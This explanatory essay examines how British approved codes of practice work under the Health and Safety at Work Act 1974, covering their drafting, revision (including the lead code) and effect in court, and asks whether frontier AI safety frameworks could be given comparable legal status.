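# Giving frontier AI safety practices the legal weight of an approved code of practice

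## What is an approved code of practice, and what is a frontier safety framework?

An approved code of practice is practical guidance on how to meet a legal duty. A public authority approves it under a statute, and it has a defined effect in court. The best-known examples come from British health and safety law, where the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, approves codes with the consent of a government minister. Nobody has to follow a code, but an employer who is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant part must show that it complied with the law in some other way.

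A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The first frameworks were voluntary promises. A legislature could give the practices in them a status like that of an approved code. Whether it should depends a good deal on what problem approved codes solve, and Britain's reasons for adopting them for workplaces are unusually well documented.

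### Too much law

In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review Britain's whole system for safety at work. About 1,000 people were dying at work each year, and half a million were injured. Robens was a contentious choice because he chaired the National Coal Board, and the tribunal that investigated the 1966 Aberfan disaster, the collapse of a colliery waste tip, had strongly criticised both him and the board (Ashton, 2022, *Why Robens?*).

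The committee's report, Robens and colleagues' *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), first objected that the existing system had too much law. Nine groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, governed separate parts of the economy. In England five government departments and seven inspectorates administered them, yet some five million people worked in places that none of these laws covered. Much of the text was obsolete. One set of regulations from 1921 dealt with a lead-making process that industry had since abandoned, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before petrochemical plants reached their modern scale.

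Replacing old rules took years. Under the Acts that covered factories, shops and offices, a regulation took an average of five years to get from first draft to final version, and one took fifteen. Much of the delay came from repeated rounds of consultation, which officials held to avoid a "general objection" that would force a public inquiry.

The rules also did not cover many of the causes of injury. About four-fifths of the accidents that factories reported were what inspectors called common accidents: falls, handling injuries and misused hand tools. Perhaps one in six of these involved a breach of a specific regulation. (Ashton applies this figure to all reported accidents, but the committee's wording is narrower.) A 1966 survey gave a firmer number. Factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and attributed 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. They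 judged that more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

None of this proved that detailed rules fail. Under the old system, the death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The committee itself reported that accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after specific regulations were introduced in 1965. It worried that overall progress might have stalled while technology kept changing.

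### The committee's answer

The remedy was to take the detail out of the law. A single new Act would state the basic duties of employers and workers in general terms, and regulations under it would, wherever practicable, state only the objective. The methods would go into codes and standards, which experts could revise more easily as knowledge changed. A duty that states the result and leaves the method to the duty holder (the person or company who has the duty) is called a goal-setting duty.

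The committee had a working model in air pollution law. The Alkali Act required most of the works it covered to use the "best practicable means" of preventing offensive smoke and gases. After close discussions with everyone involved about what was technically possible, the chief inspector published standards, and works that met them were presumed to meet the requirement.

Robens and colleagues recommended that nobody make a new regulation without first considering in detail whether a code would be enough. They thought a regulation was suitable when its drafters could describe both the problem and the remedy precisely and expected neither to change. If a satisfactory code already existed or could be prepared quickly, that was a reason to prefer a code. Codes from industry bodies would also qualify once a new national safety authority had approved them. Departing from an approved code would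 not be an offence in itself, but inspectors could take the code into account when ordering an employer to improve, and either side could use it as evidence before a tribunal.

Critics saw this as deregulation. The Trades Union Congress had told the committee that safety would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties, and Ashton records that the Labour politician Neil Kinnock mocked the report: "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." The committee had anticipated this criticism. It denied that it wanted a slacker approach and argued that if industry dealt with more of its own problems, officials could concentrate on the serious ones.

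Parliament adopted much of the design in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, but it gave approved codes more force than the committee had asked for, since the Act lets a departure from a code count against a defendant in a criminal trial. Practice also differed from the committee's plan. According to *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), an account by former HSE staff, the authorities used approved codes to support regulations, not to replace them. Over time they relied more on ordinary guidance, because codes were slower and more cumbersome to produce and amend. This history suggests that an approved code may not be quick to produce, though it is quicker than the regulations of the 1960s, which were very slow.

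### The layers of the 1974 Act

The law that resulted has four layers, and the temperature of an ordinary workroom runs through all of them.

The general duty at the top requires an employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. It has no specific rules on heat or cold, but it applies to both, as it does to any other hazard.

Regulations come next. A minister makes them under the Act, and they are fully law, so breaking one is an offence. Regulation 7 of the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 covers temperature. Personnel Today's *Weekly dilemma* quotes it as requiring that the temperature inside buildings during working hours "shall be reasonable". An office and a cold store need different temperatures, and the regulation sets no number for either.

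The minimum temperature for indoor work is in the approved code. HSE's *What the law says* gives it as normally 16°C, or 13°C if much of the work involves rigorous physical effort. An employer whose office is at 14°C has not committed an offence merely by missing that figure, but in a prosecution under regulation 7 the employer would have to satisfy the court that 14°C was still reasonable.

Guidance, the lowest layer, is official advice on meeting a duty and has no special statutory effect in court. On temperature, for example, HSE offers a heat stress checklist, and its *Cold stress* refers employers to British Standards but lets them show compliance by other means. HSE gives employers less assurance about following guidance than about following an approved code. HSE (2024) says employers who follow guidance will "normally" be doing enough to comply with the law. It omits "normally" for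 an approved code, saying that employers who follow the advice will be doing enough on the specific matters the code covers.

Heat differs from cold because British law sets no maximum temperature for workplaces. The owner of a hot warehouse still owes the general duty and must keep the temperature reasonable. But a prosecutor has no upper figure in the code to start from, and must use other evidence to persuade the court that the warehouse was too hot. In UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a written answer on heat and staff uniforms, the minister Stephen Timms said in September that HSE would consult on changes to the workplace code, including the parts on temperature, so this gap may narrow.

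### What "reasonably practicable" means

The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" limit the general duty, and Ashton describes them as the concession needed to get such broad duties into the Act. Their meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The duty holder may leave out a precaution only if there is a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

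This requires more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a handrail costs £2,000 and would prevent accidents fairly valued at £1,500. A company that only compared the two sums would not install it, but the *Edwards* test would require it to, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The court set no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so the answer depends on judgment and on how well anyone can estimate the risk.

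An approved code relieves employers of some of that judgment. Where the regulator has already decided what good precautions look like for a common hazard, a small firm can follow the code instead of doing the weighing from scratch. A firm with a better idea can still use it, but must defend it if things go wrong.

### Frontier safety frameworks

AI companies write frontier safety frameworks for their own models. METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. A typical framework lists a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. For each, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which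 the model would need stronger protection. The developer commits to testing its models against these thresholds, protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft, and adding safeguards before release. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises because governments did not think they knew enough to write rules. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Weeks later, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of what those policies might contain. The catalogue made nothing compulsory, and noted that processes and practice were still evolving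 and that some of the listed measures might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. It suggested, in the language of British safety law, that a developer might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in METR's December 2025 comparison, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. In California, frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, since Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

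### What approval would have to settle

Asking whether frontier safety practices could have the weight of an approved code means asking which authority would approve which practices, under which legal duty, and what effect its approval would have in court.

The practices need to be named individually because a framework can contain very different kinds of provision. It may include a specific test for biological weapons capability, a level of security for model weights, a procedure for internal sign-off and a general intention to consult outsiders. The 1974 Act allows HSE to approve all or part of a code that somebody else has written, so there is precedent for approving only part of a document.

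An approved code needs a legal duty behind it because the code is guidance on how to comply with that duty. The figure of 16°C carries weight in court only because regulation 7 requires a reasonable temperature. A capability threshold would need a comparable duty, perhaps one to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse so far as is reasonably practicable. Without one, a prosecutor would have no offence to charge, even if the government had endorsed the framework.

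The approving body would need enough expertise to recognize practices that are convenient for developers but not sound, and enough independence from developers to reject them. The importance of its judgment depends on the legal effect of approval. Under the mildest rule, a court may consider the code as evidence, as Robens and colleagues proposed for their tribunals. The 1974 Act goes further and requires a defendant who departed from the code to show that it complied by other means. Under a rule of deemed compliance, anyone who follows the code has met the duty, even if the code later proves inadequate. This rule would give developers the most certainty but leave the public most exposed to mistakes in the code.

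## How is an approved code written, consulted on and revised?

HSE approves codes under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The section is about a page long and contains almost nothing on how to write a code. Most of it covers whom HSE must ask before a document gains legal status and how HSE can later change or remove that status.

### The steps in section 16

HSE may approve a code only to give practical guidance on the general duties in the Act, on regulations made under it (apart from some transport rules), or on certain older safety laws still in force.

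The Act does not specify who drafts the text. HSE can write a code itself, issue one that somebody else prepared, or approve one that another body has published or plans to publish, provided it considers the code suitable as practical guidance. When another body issues the code, HSE may also approve only part of it. If a trade association published forty pages on a cutting machine, ten on guarding the blade and the rest on maintenance and storage, HSE could approve the ten pages on guarding and leave the others as ordinary advice. A law on frontier AI would probably need the powers to approve codes written by others and to approve only part of a code, because developers have already written their frameworks and parts of a typical framework are too general to serve as practical guidance.

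Northern Ireland has its own health and safety law, but parts of it, such as the regulations on lead, mirror British law. Its regulator approves codes that HSE wrote for Great Britain, which saves it from drafting its own. The same text can therefore have legal status in both jurisdictions, by a separate decision in each.

Before it approves a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, and the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) can direct it to consult others. It must then obtain the minister's consent. The minister can block a code, but section 16 does not let the minister approve one that HSE has not put forward. Section 16 also gives Parliament no part in the decision, whereas ministers lay new regulations before Parliament.

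Once it has consent, HSE issues a written notice that identifies the code, gives the date approval takes effect and lists the legal provisions for which HSE has approved it. The code has special status only under those provisions.

HSE can revise all or part of a code that it wrote, and it can approve a revision of any approved code. Either way, it has to consult and obtain consent again, then issue a new notice. The Act has no lighter procedure for small corrections. If an outside author rewrites an approved code, the new wording has no special status until HSE approves it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could rewrite its framework as often as it liked without altering the approved version.

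Section 15 of the Act lets regulations refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", so its author's later edits take effect automatically. An AI law that borrowed this wording would give a framework's author far more control than section 16 would.

HSE can also withdraw its approval. It needs the minister's consent, must first consult the same bodies as for a new code, and must issue a notice giving the date on which approval ends. Section 16 sets no expiry date or timetable for review, so a code keeps its status until HSE acts.

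### What HSE does by habit

Section 16 does not mention the public, employers or trade unions. HSE could lawfully approve a code after writing to only a few departments and expert bodies, if it thought those were the appropriate ones and the minister had not named others.

In practice HSE does much more. It usually publishes its proposals, invites anyone to respond and promises to summarise the responses. On the response form for its 2026 consultation on lead, for instance, HSE included boxes for employers, employees, union representatives, safety representatives, local authorities and members of the public, and asked whether respondents would join future working groups on guidance. HSE often talks to industry before it publishes anything, and may also consult outside scientists about its evidence.

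Some of HSE's openness follows from other rules. Section 50 of the Act separately requires HSE to consult on proposals for regulations, and HSE relied on that duty for the lead consultation because it wanted to change the regulations and the code together. It also follows the government's general principles on consultation. But when a code is proposed without changes to regulations, openness depends mostly on custom. A country that copied section 16 into an AI law would get HSE's wide discretion but not its custom of consulting openly, so it would have to write public consultation into the statute if it wanted it.

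### When HSE prefers a code to guidance or regulations

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, has an appendix on choosing between kinds of rule. HSE starts from the general duties and moves to something stronger only when it has a reason to.

The general duties may be enough. HSE considers guidance if enforcing them has failed, or if employers are very unsure what the duties require. Guidance may not be enough if firms seem likely to ignore it, given their compliance record, or if it would leave too wide a gap between average firms and poor ones. HSE may also have reason to go further if those affected generally think guidance leaves too much to the discretion of employers or inspectors.

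The next option is an approved code. HSE thought codes would work particularly well in four situations:

- Technology is developing rapidly and offers new ways of achieving good practice.
- Circumstances vary so much that firms need to use different approaches.
- Firms in the industry are much alike, well organised and able to regulate themselves to some extent.
- The code can in effect define what is reasonably practicable.

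HSE explained the last point by saying that a clear definition stops firms from overreacting, inspectors from asking for too much, and consultants from selling precautions that nobody needs. It also works against firms that do too little.

HSE also listed cases where a code would not be enough. Some hazards need an absolute rule with no alternatives, and public concern may require something firmer than a code. HSE also said that a code needs a sufficiently strong statutory "peg", meaning a legal duty on which to base its contents, because it did not want codes to introduce higher duties "by the back door". Several other criteria concerned European directives, which no longer bind Britain.

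Regulations that set goals rank above codes, and regulations that prescribe specific measures rank above those. What HSE called process regulations can require a firm to notify the regulator of a hazard, to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe), or to obtain a licence. HSE generally kept these as a last resort because they take a lot of resources.

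Frontier AI meets some of the criteria for a code, because the technology moves quickly and a small number of companies build the most capable models. But the appendix also lists high risks, societal concern and new hazards as reasons for prescriptive regulation, in the last case so that everyone acts consistently. It does not explain how to choose between a code and prescriptive regulation when a hazard is new and the technology for controlling it is developing fast. HSE has to make that judgment, and the appendix mainly lists the reasons it may give.

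### The Löfstedt review

By 2011 HSE had about 53 approved codes. That March a minister asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, to look for ways to reduce the burden of health and safety regulation on business without losing the progress Britain had made.

*Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011) found no case for radically changing the law. A wide range of those who gave evidence supported approved codes in principle and saw them as a vital link between broad legal duties and detailed guidance. Codes were most useful where a regulation contained words such as "suitable and sufficient", because a code could illustrate what those words required in particular circumstances. Small firms stood to gain the most because they seldom had their own specialists.

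The complaints were about the documents themselves. Some respondents found codes clear and concise, while others thought them too long, complex and technical for many businesses. Some codes were out of date. HSE often printed regulations, approved code and ordinary guidance in one booklet, where readers could confuse them. This was a serious fault because a paragraph's legal effect depends on which of the three it belongs to. An official review in 1994 had already found that people generally did not understand the limited role of codes, and the Health and Safety Commission, then the body above HSE, had promised to re-examine the codes.

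Löfstedt recommended that HSE review every code and complete the first phase by June 2012. HSE was to check whether each code was still necessary, gave an unambiguous guide to the law, reflected current technology, and was presented in a way that suited its readers.

The government agreed and asked HSE to review all 52 of its codes (one fewer than Löfstedt had counted), and HSE opened a consultation in June 2012, according to Eccleston (2012) in *HSE launches consultation on codes of practice*. HSE had reviewed 32 codes by then and wanted to scrap, merge or amend all but one of them, which would leave 22, according to Brightmine's *Health and Safety Executive recommends wide-ranging ACoPs shake-up*. Brightmine's *Health and Safety Executive consults on review of Approved Codes of Practice* reports that HSE also proposed to limit each document to 32 pages except in exceptional circumstances.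 HSE aimed to finish with the codes that needed only minor amendments or none by the end of 2014.

The best-known code on the list for removal supported the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which require every employer to assess risks. Löfstedt had called the code a key publication and asked for a comprehensive review of it, with small firms in mind. Some respondents had wanted it to stress that employers need to record only the significant findings of a risk assessment, since many businesses felt they had to write a separate assessment for every hazard. HSE went further than Löfstedt had asked and proposed to replace the code with "more specific, updated guidance". It withdrew the code in 2013.

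Employers' legal duties under the 1999 regulations, including the duty to assess risks, did not change, but prosecutors could no longer rely on an approved code for those regulations. HSE had in effect decided that its most general code was more useful as ordinary advice. This is a reason for caution about approving a whole AI safety framework, because its broadest passages, on governance and risk assessment in general, resemble the material from which HSE removed approved status.

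### A live revision: lead at work

The codes that remained after the 2012 clear-out have not all stayed current. For example, HSE issued the third edition of its code on lead in 2002 and is now trying to replace it.

The code supports the Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002. Employers must put workers with significant exposure to lead under medical surveillance, which includes regular blood tests. About 5,100 people were under surveillance in 2023/24, fewer than 300 of them women. The regulations set two thresholds for blood lead, measured in micrograms per decilitre. At the action level, currently 50 for most employees, the employer must urgently investigate the cause, review its precautions and try to lower the worker's level. At the suspension level, currently 60, the employer must normally stop the person from working with lead. The code and the guidance printed with it explain how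 to carry out these duties.

HSE's scientific case was that harm begins well below those figures. A working group reviewed toxicity studies, British test results and the opinion of the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee. It found that problems including raised blood pressure and impaired kidney function became observable from about 18 micrograms. In October 2024 HSE took its assessment to the Workplace Health Expert Committee, a panel of independent advisers. The panel was content for the proposals to go to consultation, and agreed that HSE lacked the evidence to propose new limits for lead in the air.

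Next, in November 2024, HSE's Board agreed to ask the minister for permission to consult informally (HSE, 2024). The Board also asked staff whether the new levels for people able to bear children could take effect sooner, since many affected employers were already working at or below them.

Informal talks with businesses began in early 2025, and a survey followed in May and June. It drew 129 responses, including 86 from businesses that monitored their workers' blood, or roughly 27 per cent of those that report such results to HSE. These contacts affected the proposals before the public saw them. HSE had first considered an action level of 2 and a suspension level of 5 for "women of reproductive capacity" (the regulations' term). People in the industry objected that background lead in Britain and the difficulty of measuring such low levels made those figures impractical, and that the figures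 might seem to bar women from the work. HSE raised them to 5 and 7.5. The change may be sensible, but it shows how much can change before a formal consultation opens, when the firms the rules cover are the most likely to be taking part.

HSE opened the public consultation on 30 March 2026 with *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations (2002)* (2026). For most employees, it proposed cutting the action level from 50 to 20 in October 2027 and to 10 two years later, and the suspension level from 60 to 30 and then to 15. Workers under 18 would have the same levels as adults, and the lower figures for women would apply from October 2027. HSE asked detailed questions about cost and estimated, for example, that a medium or large firm that had to upgrade its respiratory equipment for the first stage would pay around £61,000.

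The consultation document presents the changes to the code as a long table of intended amendments and not as redrafted text. Many follow directly from the new blood levels. Others have nothing to do with them:

- The notice of approval refers to the Health and Safety Commission, which ceased to exist in 2008.
- Several passages refer to chemical labelling regulations that new rules replaced in 2015.
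- The definition of biological monitoring names a laboratory method that HSE wants to replace with a newer one.
- Some entries cover postal addresses, old forms and medical inspectors at area offices where none now work.

HSE could have corrected the approved text at any time, because section 16 lets it revise any part of a code. But even a short list of corrections would have needed fresh consultation and consent, which may be one reason the errors stayed. The lead code is good evidence that giving a regulator the power to revise a code does not ensure that it will.

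The table also covers a concession for people who have worked with lead for many years. Lead builds up in bone and can take decades to clear, so some of these workers have high readings from past exposure. The booklet allows an employer to keep them at work if certain conditions apply, although the concession has no legal status. HSE now thinks that the concession, if kept, belongs in the regulations, with the code explaining how to use it. HSE proposed ending the concession by October 2034. The booklet has combined an approved code with an informal exception to a limit in the regulations for more than twenty years, and Löfstedt's respondents found this kind of mixture confusing.

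People who repair old buildings opposed the limits. *Leadwork in conservation* (2026), from the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings (SPAB), calls them well-intentioned but too broad and warns of substantial effects on craft leadworkers. HSE extended the consultation deadline from 24 May to 7 June, and *HSE Extends Deadline for Consultation on Proposed Changes* (2026), from the Institute of Conservation (Icon), welcomes the extra time for the heritage sector to consider the implications.

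The revision is unfinished. In UK Parliament's *Blood* (2026), a written answer of 23 September, the minister Baroness Sherlock said HSE would continue its analysis and engagement "in the coming months" before making any further recommendations. HSE therefore still has to settle the proposals, get agreement across government to new regulations, and ask for the minister's consent to a fourth edition of the code.

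### How long a code takes

That answer came 22 months after the Board first discussed the lead proposals. If the new levels take effect in October 2027, the process will have taken nearly three years. Most of that time has gone on the limits, which are in the regulations, so changing the code alone might have been faster.

A revision to an approved code can spend well over a year in preparation before the public sees it, even if the regulations behind the code stay the same. The HSE Board's agenda for January 2025 included changes to the workplace code, which contains the minimum temperature of 16°C, and to its guidance, with no mention of amending the regulations (HSE, 2025). In September 2026, about twenty months later, ministers were still saying that HSE would consult.

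HSE withdrew the general management code more quickly, proposing the withdrawal in June 2012 and completing it the following year, although the Act requires the same consultation and consent for withdrawal as for approval. Revising the lead code has probably taken longer because there is more work around the statutory steps. HSE has had to gather medical evidence, estimate costs, negotiate with several industries and go through more than a hundred pages of text, whereas for the withdrawal it had to persuade people that ordinary guidance would do.

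## What does an approved code do in court?

Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets out the legal effect of an approved code in three short subsections.

### The wording of section 17

Under section 17(1), failing to follow an approved code does not in itself make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings. A prosecutor therefore has to charge a company with breaching a general duty or a regulation, not with breaking a code. The rest of section 17 applies only in criminal trials, and only if an approved code for that duty or regulation was in force at the time of the alleged offence.

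The first part of subsection (2) makes any provision of the code admissible as evidence if the court thinks it relevant to the duty in question. Either side can rely on the provision.

The second part is stronger. If the prosecutor proves that the defendant failed to follow a relevant provision of the code, the court must treat as proved the matter that the provision covers, unless it is satisfied that the defendant complied with the law on that matter in some other way. This is a rebuttable presumption, which means that it is up to the defendant to show otherwise.

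The presumption in the Act covers only a "matter" that the prosecutor has to prove. An offence usually involves several such matters, and the prosecutor still has to prove the ones the code does not deal with. HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for its own prosecutors, describes the presumption more broadly, treating a failure to follow the code as proof that the defendant contravened the legal requirement.

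Under subsection (3), a court accepts that a notice of approval is genuine, and that the code in front of it is the one HSE approved, unless somebody proves otherwise.

### A prosecution, step by step

Suppose a mail-order company let its packing room fall to 14°C for three weeks in January. HSE prosecutes it in a magistrates' court under regulation 7, which requires a reasonable temperature indoors during working hours. The company pleads not guilty.

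The prosecutor first has to prove beyond reasonable doubt, as in any criminal case, that the company was responsible for the workplace, that people were working there, and that the temperature was 14°C. The code does not help prove any of these facts.

The prosecutor then produces the workplace code and the notice of approval, and the magistrates decide which passages are relevant. They would admit the passage on minimum temperatures but not, say, those on washing facilities. Section 17 does not apply to ordinary guidance, even if HSE printed it in the same booklet.

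Next, the prosecutor must show that the company did not follow the code, which may be difficult. The code's minimum of 16°C drops to 13°C for strenuous work, and the company says that its packers spent the day lifting heavy boxes. The company does not have to prove this, because the prosecutor must prove that the work was light enough for the 16°C minimum to apply. If the magistrates have a reasonable doubt about that, the presumption does not arise, and the prosecutor would need other evidence that 14°C was unreasonable. That would be harder to argue because the code accepts 13°C for heavy work.

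Now suppose that the packers sat at benches and labelled small parcels. Once the prosecutor proves that the company missed the minimum, the magistrates must take it as proved that the temperature was not reasonable, unless the company satisfies them that it was. The company might call evidence that heaters under the benches kept the packers warm. It only has to show that its case is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Evidence that heating the whole room would have cost a lot would probably not help much, because regulation 7 has no exception for measures that are not reasonably practicable.

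If the evidence about the heaters were evenly balanced, the magistrates would have to convict. Without an approved code, they would have to acquit, because the prosecutor would need to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the temperature was unreasonable.

### Duties where the employer already has to prove its case

Many duties in British safety law apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Whether or not there is a code, section 40 of the Act makes a defendant accused of breaching one of these duties prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

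The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled what the prosecutor must still prove in *R v Chargot* (2008). Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and according to the law firm CMS's *R v Chargot*, investigators never established its precise cause. The Lords rejected the defence's argument that a prosecutor had to identify and prove the acts or omissions that breached the general duties. The prosecutor only has to prove that the employer did not achieve the result the duty describes, and the employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. *Practice and Procedure*, a case summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, adds that the defendant must still have fair notice of the claim against it.

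In *R v Squibb Group Ltd* (2019), the Court of Appeal recorded three questions that the trial judge had put to the jury in a case about asbestos at a London school. The jury had to be sure that Squibb, a demolition contractor, was an employer, and that its work had exposed people to a health risk from asbestos. If so, Squibb had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. The jury convicted Squibb over the risk to its own workers but acquitted it over the risk to everyone else. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Squibb's workers had been exposed to much more asbestos, so the jury could reasonably expect the company to do more to protect them.

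For duties like these, an approved code changes the burden of proof very little, because the employer already has to prove what was reasonably practicable. On a literal reading, the presumption in section 17 does not apply to that issue, since it covers only matters that the prosecutor has to prove.

A prosecutor may have little need for codes after a serious accident, as *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) shows. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through the gap beside a pair of electric gates and pressed the button that opened them, and the gates crushed him against a pillar. At the trial of the company that had installed the gates' electrical parts, the prosecutor alleged breaches of various regulations, standards and codes of practice. The judge ruled that the company had no case to answer on the general duty. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling without needing to consider the codes, because the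 company had a case to answer if the gap was wide enough for a child to reach the button from outside, and it was. The court suggested that the prosecution's complicated presentation of its case might have distracted the judge.

Codes are still useful as evidence in these trials. Although the defendant has the burden of proof on which precautions were reasonably practicable, HSE advises prosecutors to show what those precautions were before they close their case, because they may not get another chance.

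The presumption has more effect when the duty doesn't include the words "reasonably practicable", as in regulation 7, or when nobody has been hurt. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that an injury at work will often itself be evidence of a breach, but that without one the prosecutor has to identify the risk and prove how the defendant breached its duty. If a provision of a code is relevant to whether people were at risk, proof that the employer ignored it could establish that they were.

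| What is in dispute | No approved code | Prosecutor proves a departure from a relevant code |
|---|---|---|
| Was the temperature reasonable? (regulation 7) | The prosecutor proves that it was not, beyond reasonable doubt | The employer proves that it was, on the balance of probabilities |
| Did the work expose people to a risk? (general duty) | The prosecutor proves that it did, beyond reasonable doubt | The court may have to take the risk as proved unless the employer satisfies it otherwise |
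| Could the employer reasonably have done more? (general duty) | The employer proves that it could not, on the balance of probabilities | The burden is the same, but the code is evidence of what was possible |

Prosecutions where no one has been injured would matter a great deal for frontier AI, since the purpose of a safety law would be to stop careless handling of a dangerous model before a catastrophe. A prosecutor would have to prove that the model created a material risk, which the Court of Appeal in *EGS* took to mean a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. Experts might argue at length about whether it did. If an approved code stated which safeguards a developer should add after particular test results, the prosecutor could start by proving that the developer got one of those results and did not add the safeguard.

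### Is it fair to reverse the burden of proof?

The main objection to reverse burdens is that a court can convict a defendant without being sure of its guilt. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, and defendants have relied on it more than once to challenge section 40.

The leading challenge was *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2002. Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB had crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. His lawyers argued that section 40 should impose only an evidential burden. He would then have had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor would have had to disprove his case beyond reasonable doubt, as with self-defence in an assault trial.

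The court held that section 40 imposed a full legal burden. It accepted that this made some inroad into the presumption of innocence, and that a jury might convict Davies without being sure that he could have done more. But it found the burden justified, necessary and proportionate for several reasons:

- Employers choose to run a business in a regulated field and must accept the controls that go with it.
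- The facts they need for their defence are within their own knowledge.
- If prosecutors had to disprove the defence, trials would focus on what the regulator thought the employer should have done, and not on what the employer did.
- In complicated cases, which may be the most serious ones, the defendant may be the only party with the relevant expertise.
- Davies did not face prison.

The judges added that the prosecutor's part of the case is "not a formality". It can be an obstacle if, for example, nobody knows what caused an accident.

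Parliament removed the last of the court's reasons in 2008, when it introduced prison sentences of up to two years for these offences. Lord Hope considered the change in *Chargot* and still thought the burden proportionate, given the purpose of the Act. Green and Moody (2021) reported in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* that the average fine per conviction rose from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 in 2019/20, and that about 8 per cent of convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody.

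The most recent challenge followed the death of a nursing home resident who had been badly scalded in a bath. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), the company that ran the home and one of its directors asked the Court of Appeal to reconsider *Davies*. They argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence itself and not a separate defence, so the prosecutor should have to prove it. They also argued that conditions had changed, because HSE had strong powers to investigate, both sides now routinely called expert witnesses, and a 1994 Act had allowed courts to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence.

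The court refused permission to appeal. The House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot* (2008), and the judges considered themselves bound by that. They said the burden was not disproportionate, but they did not examine the newer arguments in any detail. The law is therefore settled, though mainly because of *Chargot*.

These cases all concerned section 40. Section 17 is milder in one way, because the prosecutor first has to prove that the defendant departed from a specific, published provision. But while Parliament itself set the limits of section 40, HSE and a minister settle the wording of that provision without a vote in Parliament, so they decide in effect when the burden of proof moves.

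Part of the reasoning in *Davies* fits AI developers well, because they choose to build frontier models and usually know more about them than a regulator does. But the court also assumed that a defendant would not find it difficult to prove its case. A developer might use a safeguard that differed from the code but worked just as well, and have no accepted way to show that it did. A reverse burden would then push the developer towards following the code even where it had a better alternative.

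### What protection does an employer get for following the code?

HSE assures employers that following a code is enough on the matters it covers, but section 17 contains no such rule. The section sets out what happens to defendants who did not follow a code, and gives those who did only the right to use the code as evidence.

This evidence would usually be strong. An employer that had to prove it did all that was reasonably practicable could cite the regulator's published view, and HSE would find it awkward to prosecute a company for doing what HSE had told it to do. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case, the Supreme Court largely accepted that employers could rely on an official code on noise.

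The protection is still incomplete. Prosecutors other than HSE can bring cases, as the Crown Prosecution Service did against AH Ltd. HSE's assurance also covers only the matters on which a code gives advice, so a company that guarded a machine as the code recommended could still be guilty of failing to train the person who used it. Because the Act does not make compliance with a code conclusive, a court could also find that the advice was out of date or did not suit the workplace.

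An approved code is therefore not quite a safe harbour, although HSE's description makes it sound like one. The same would be true under an AI law modelled on section 17. If legislators wanted following the code to be a complete defence, they would have to write that into the statute. Otherwise, a court could convict a developer that followed the code knowing it was inadequate.

### Civil claims

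The presumption in section 17 applies only in criminal proceedings, so an injured worker who sues an employer cannot use it. But civil courts have used approved codes to decide what regulations mean.

CASCAIDr's *Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2017) describes a claim by a care assistant who slipped in a pool of urine in the main corridor of a care home. The vinyl floor was slippery when wet, and there had been similar accidents before. She relied on regulation 12 of the workplace regulations, which deals with floors, and the trial judge refused to take the approved code into account. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake and allowed her appeal. The judge should have looked beyond the floor's permanent features, because regular, temporary wetness could also make it unsuitable.

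Lady Justice Smith said in *Ellis* that a code written to help employers follow regulations can be of some help in interpreting those regulations. But she warned that courts should treat a code with caution because it "may be wrong" and "does not carry the authority of a decision of the courts."

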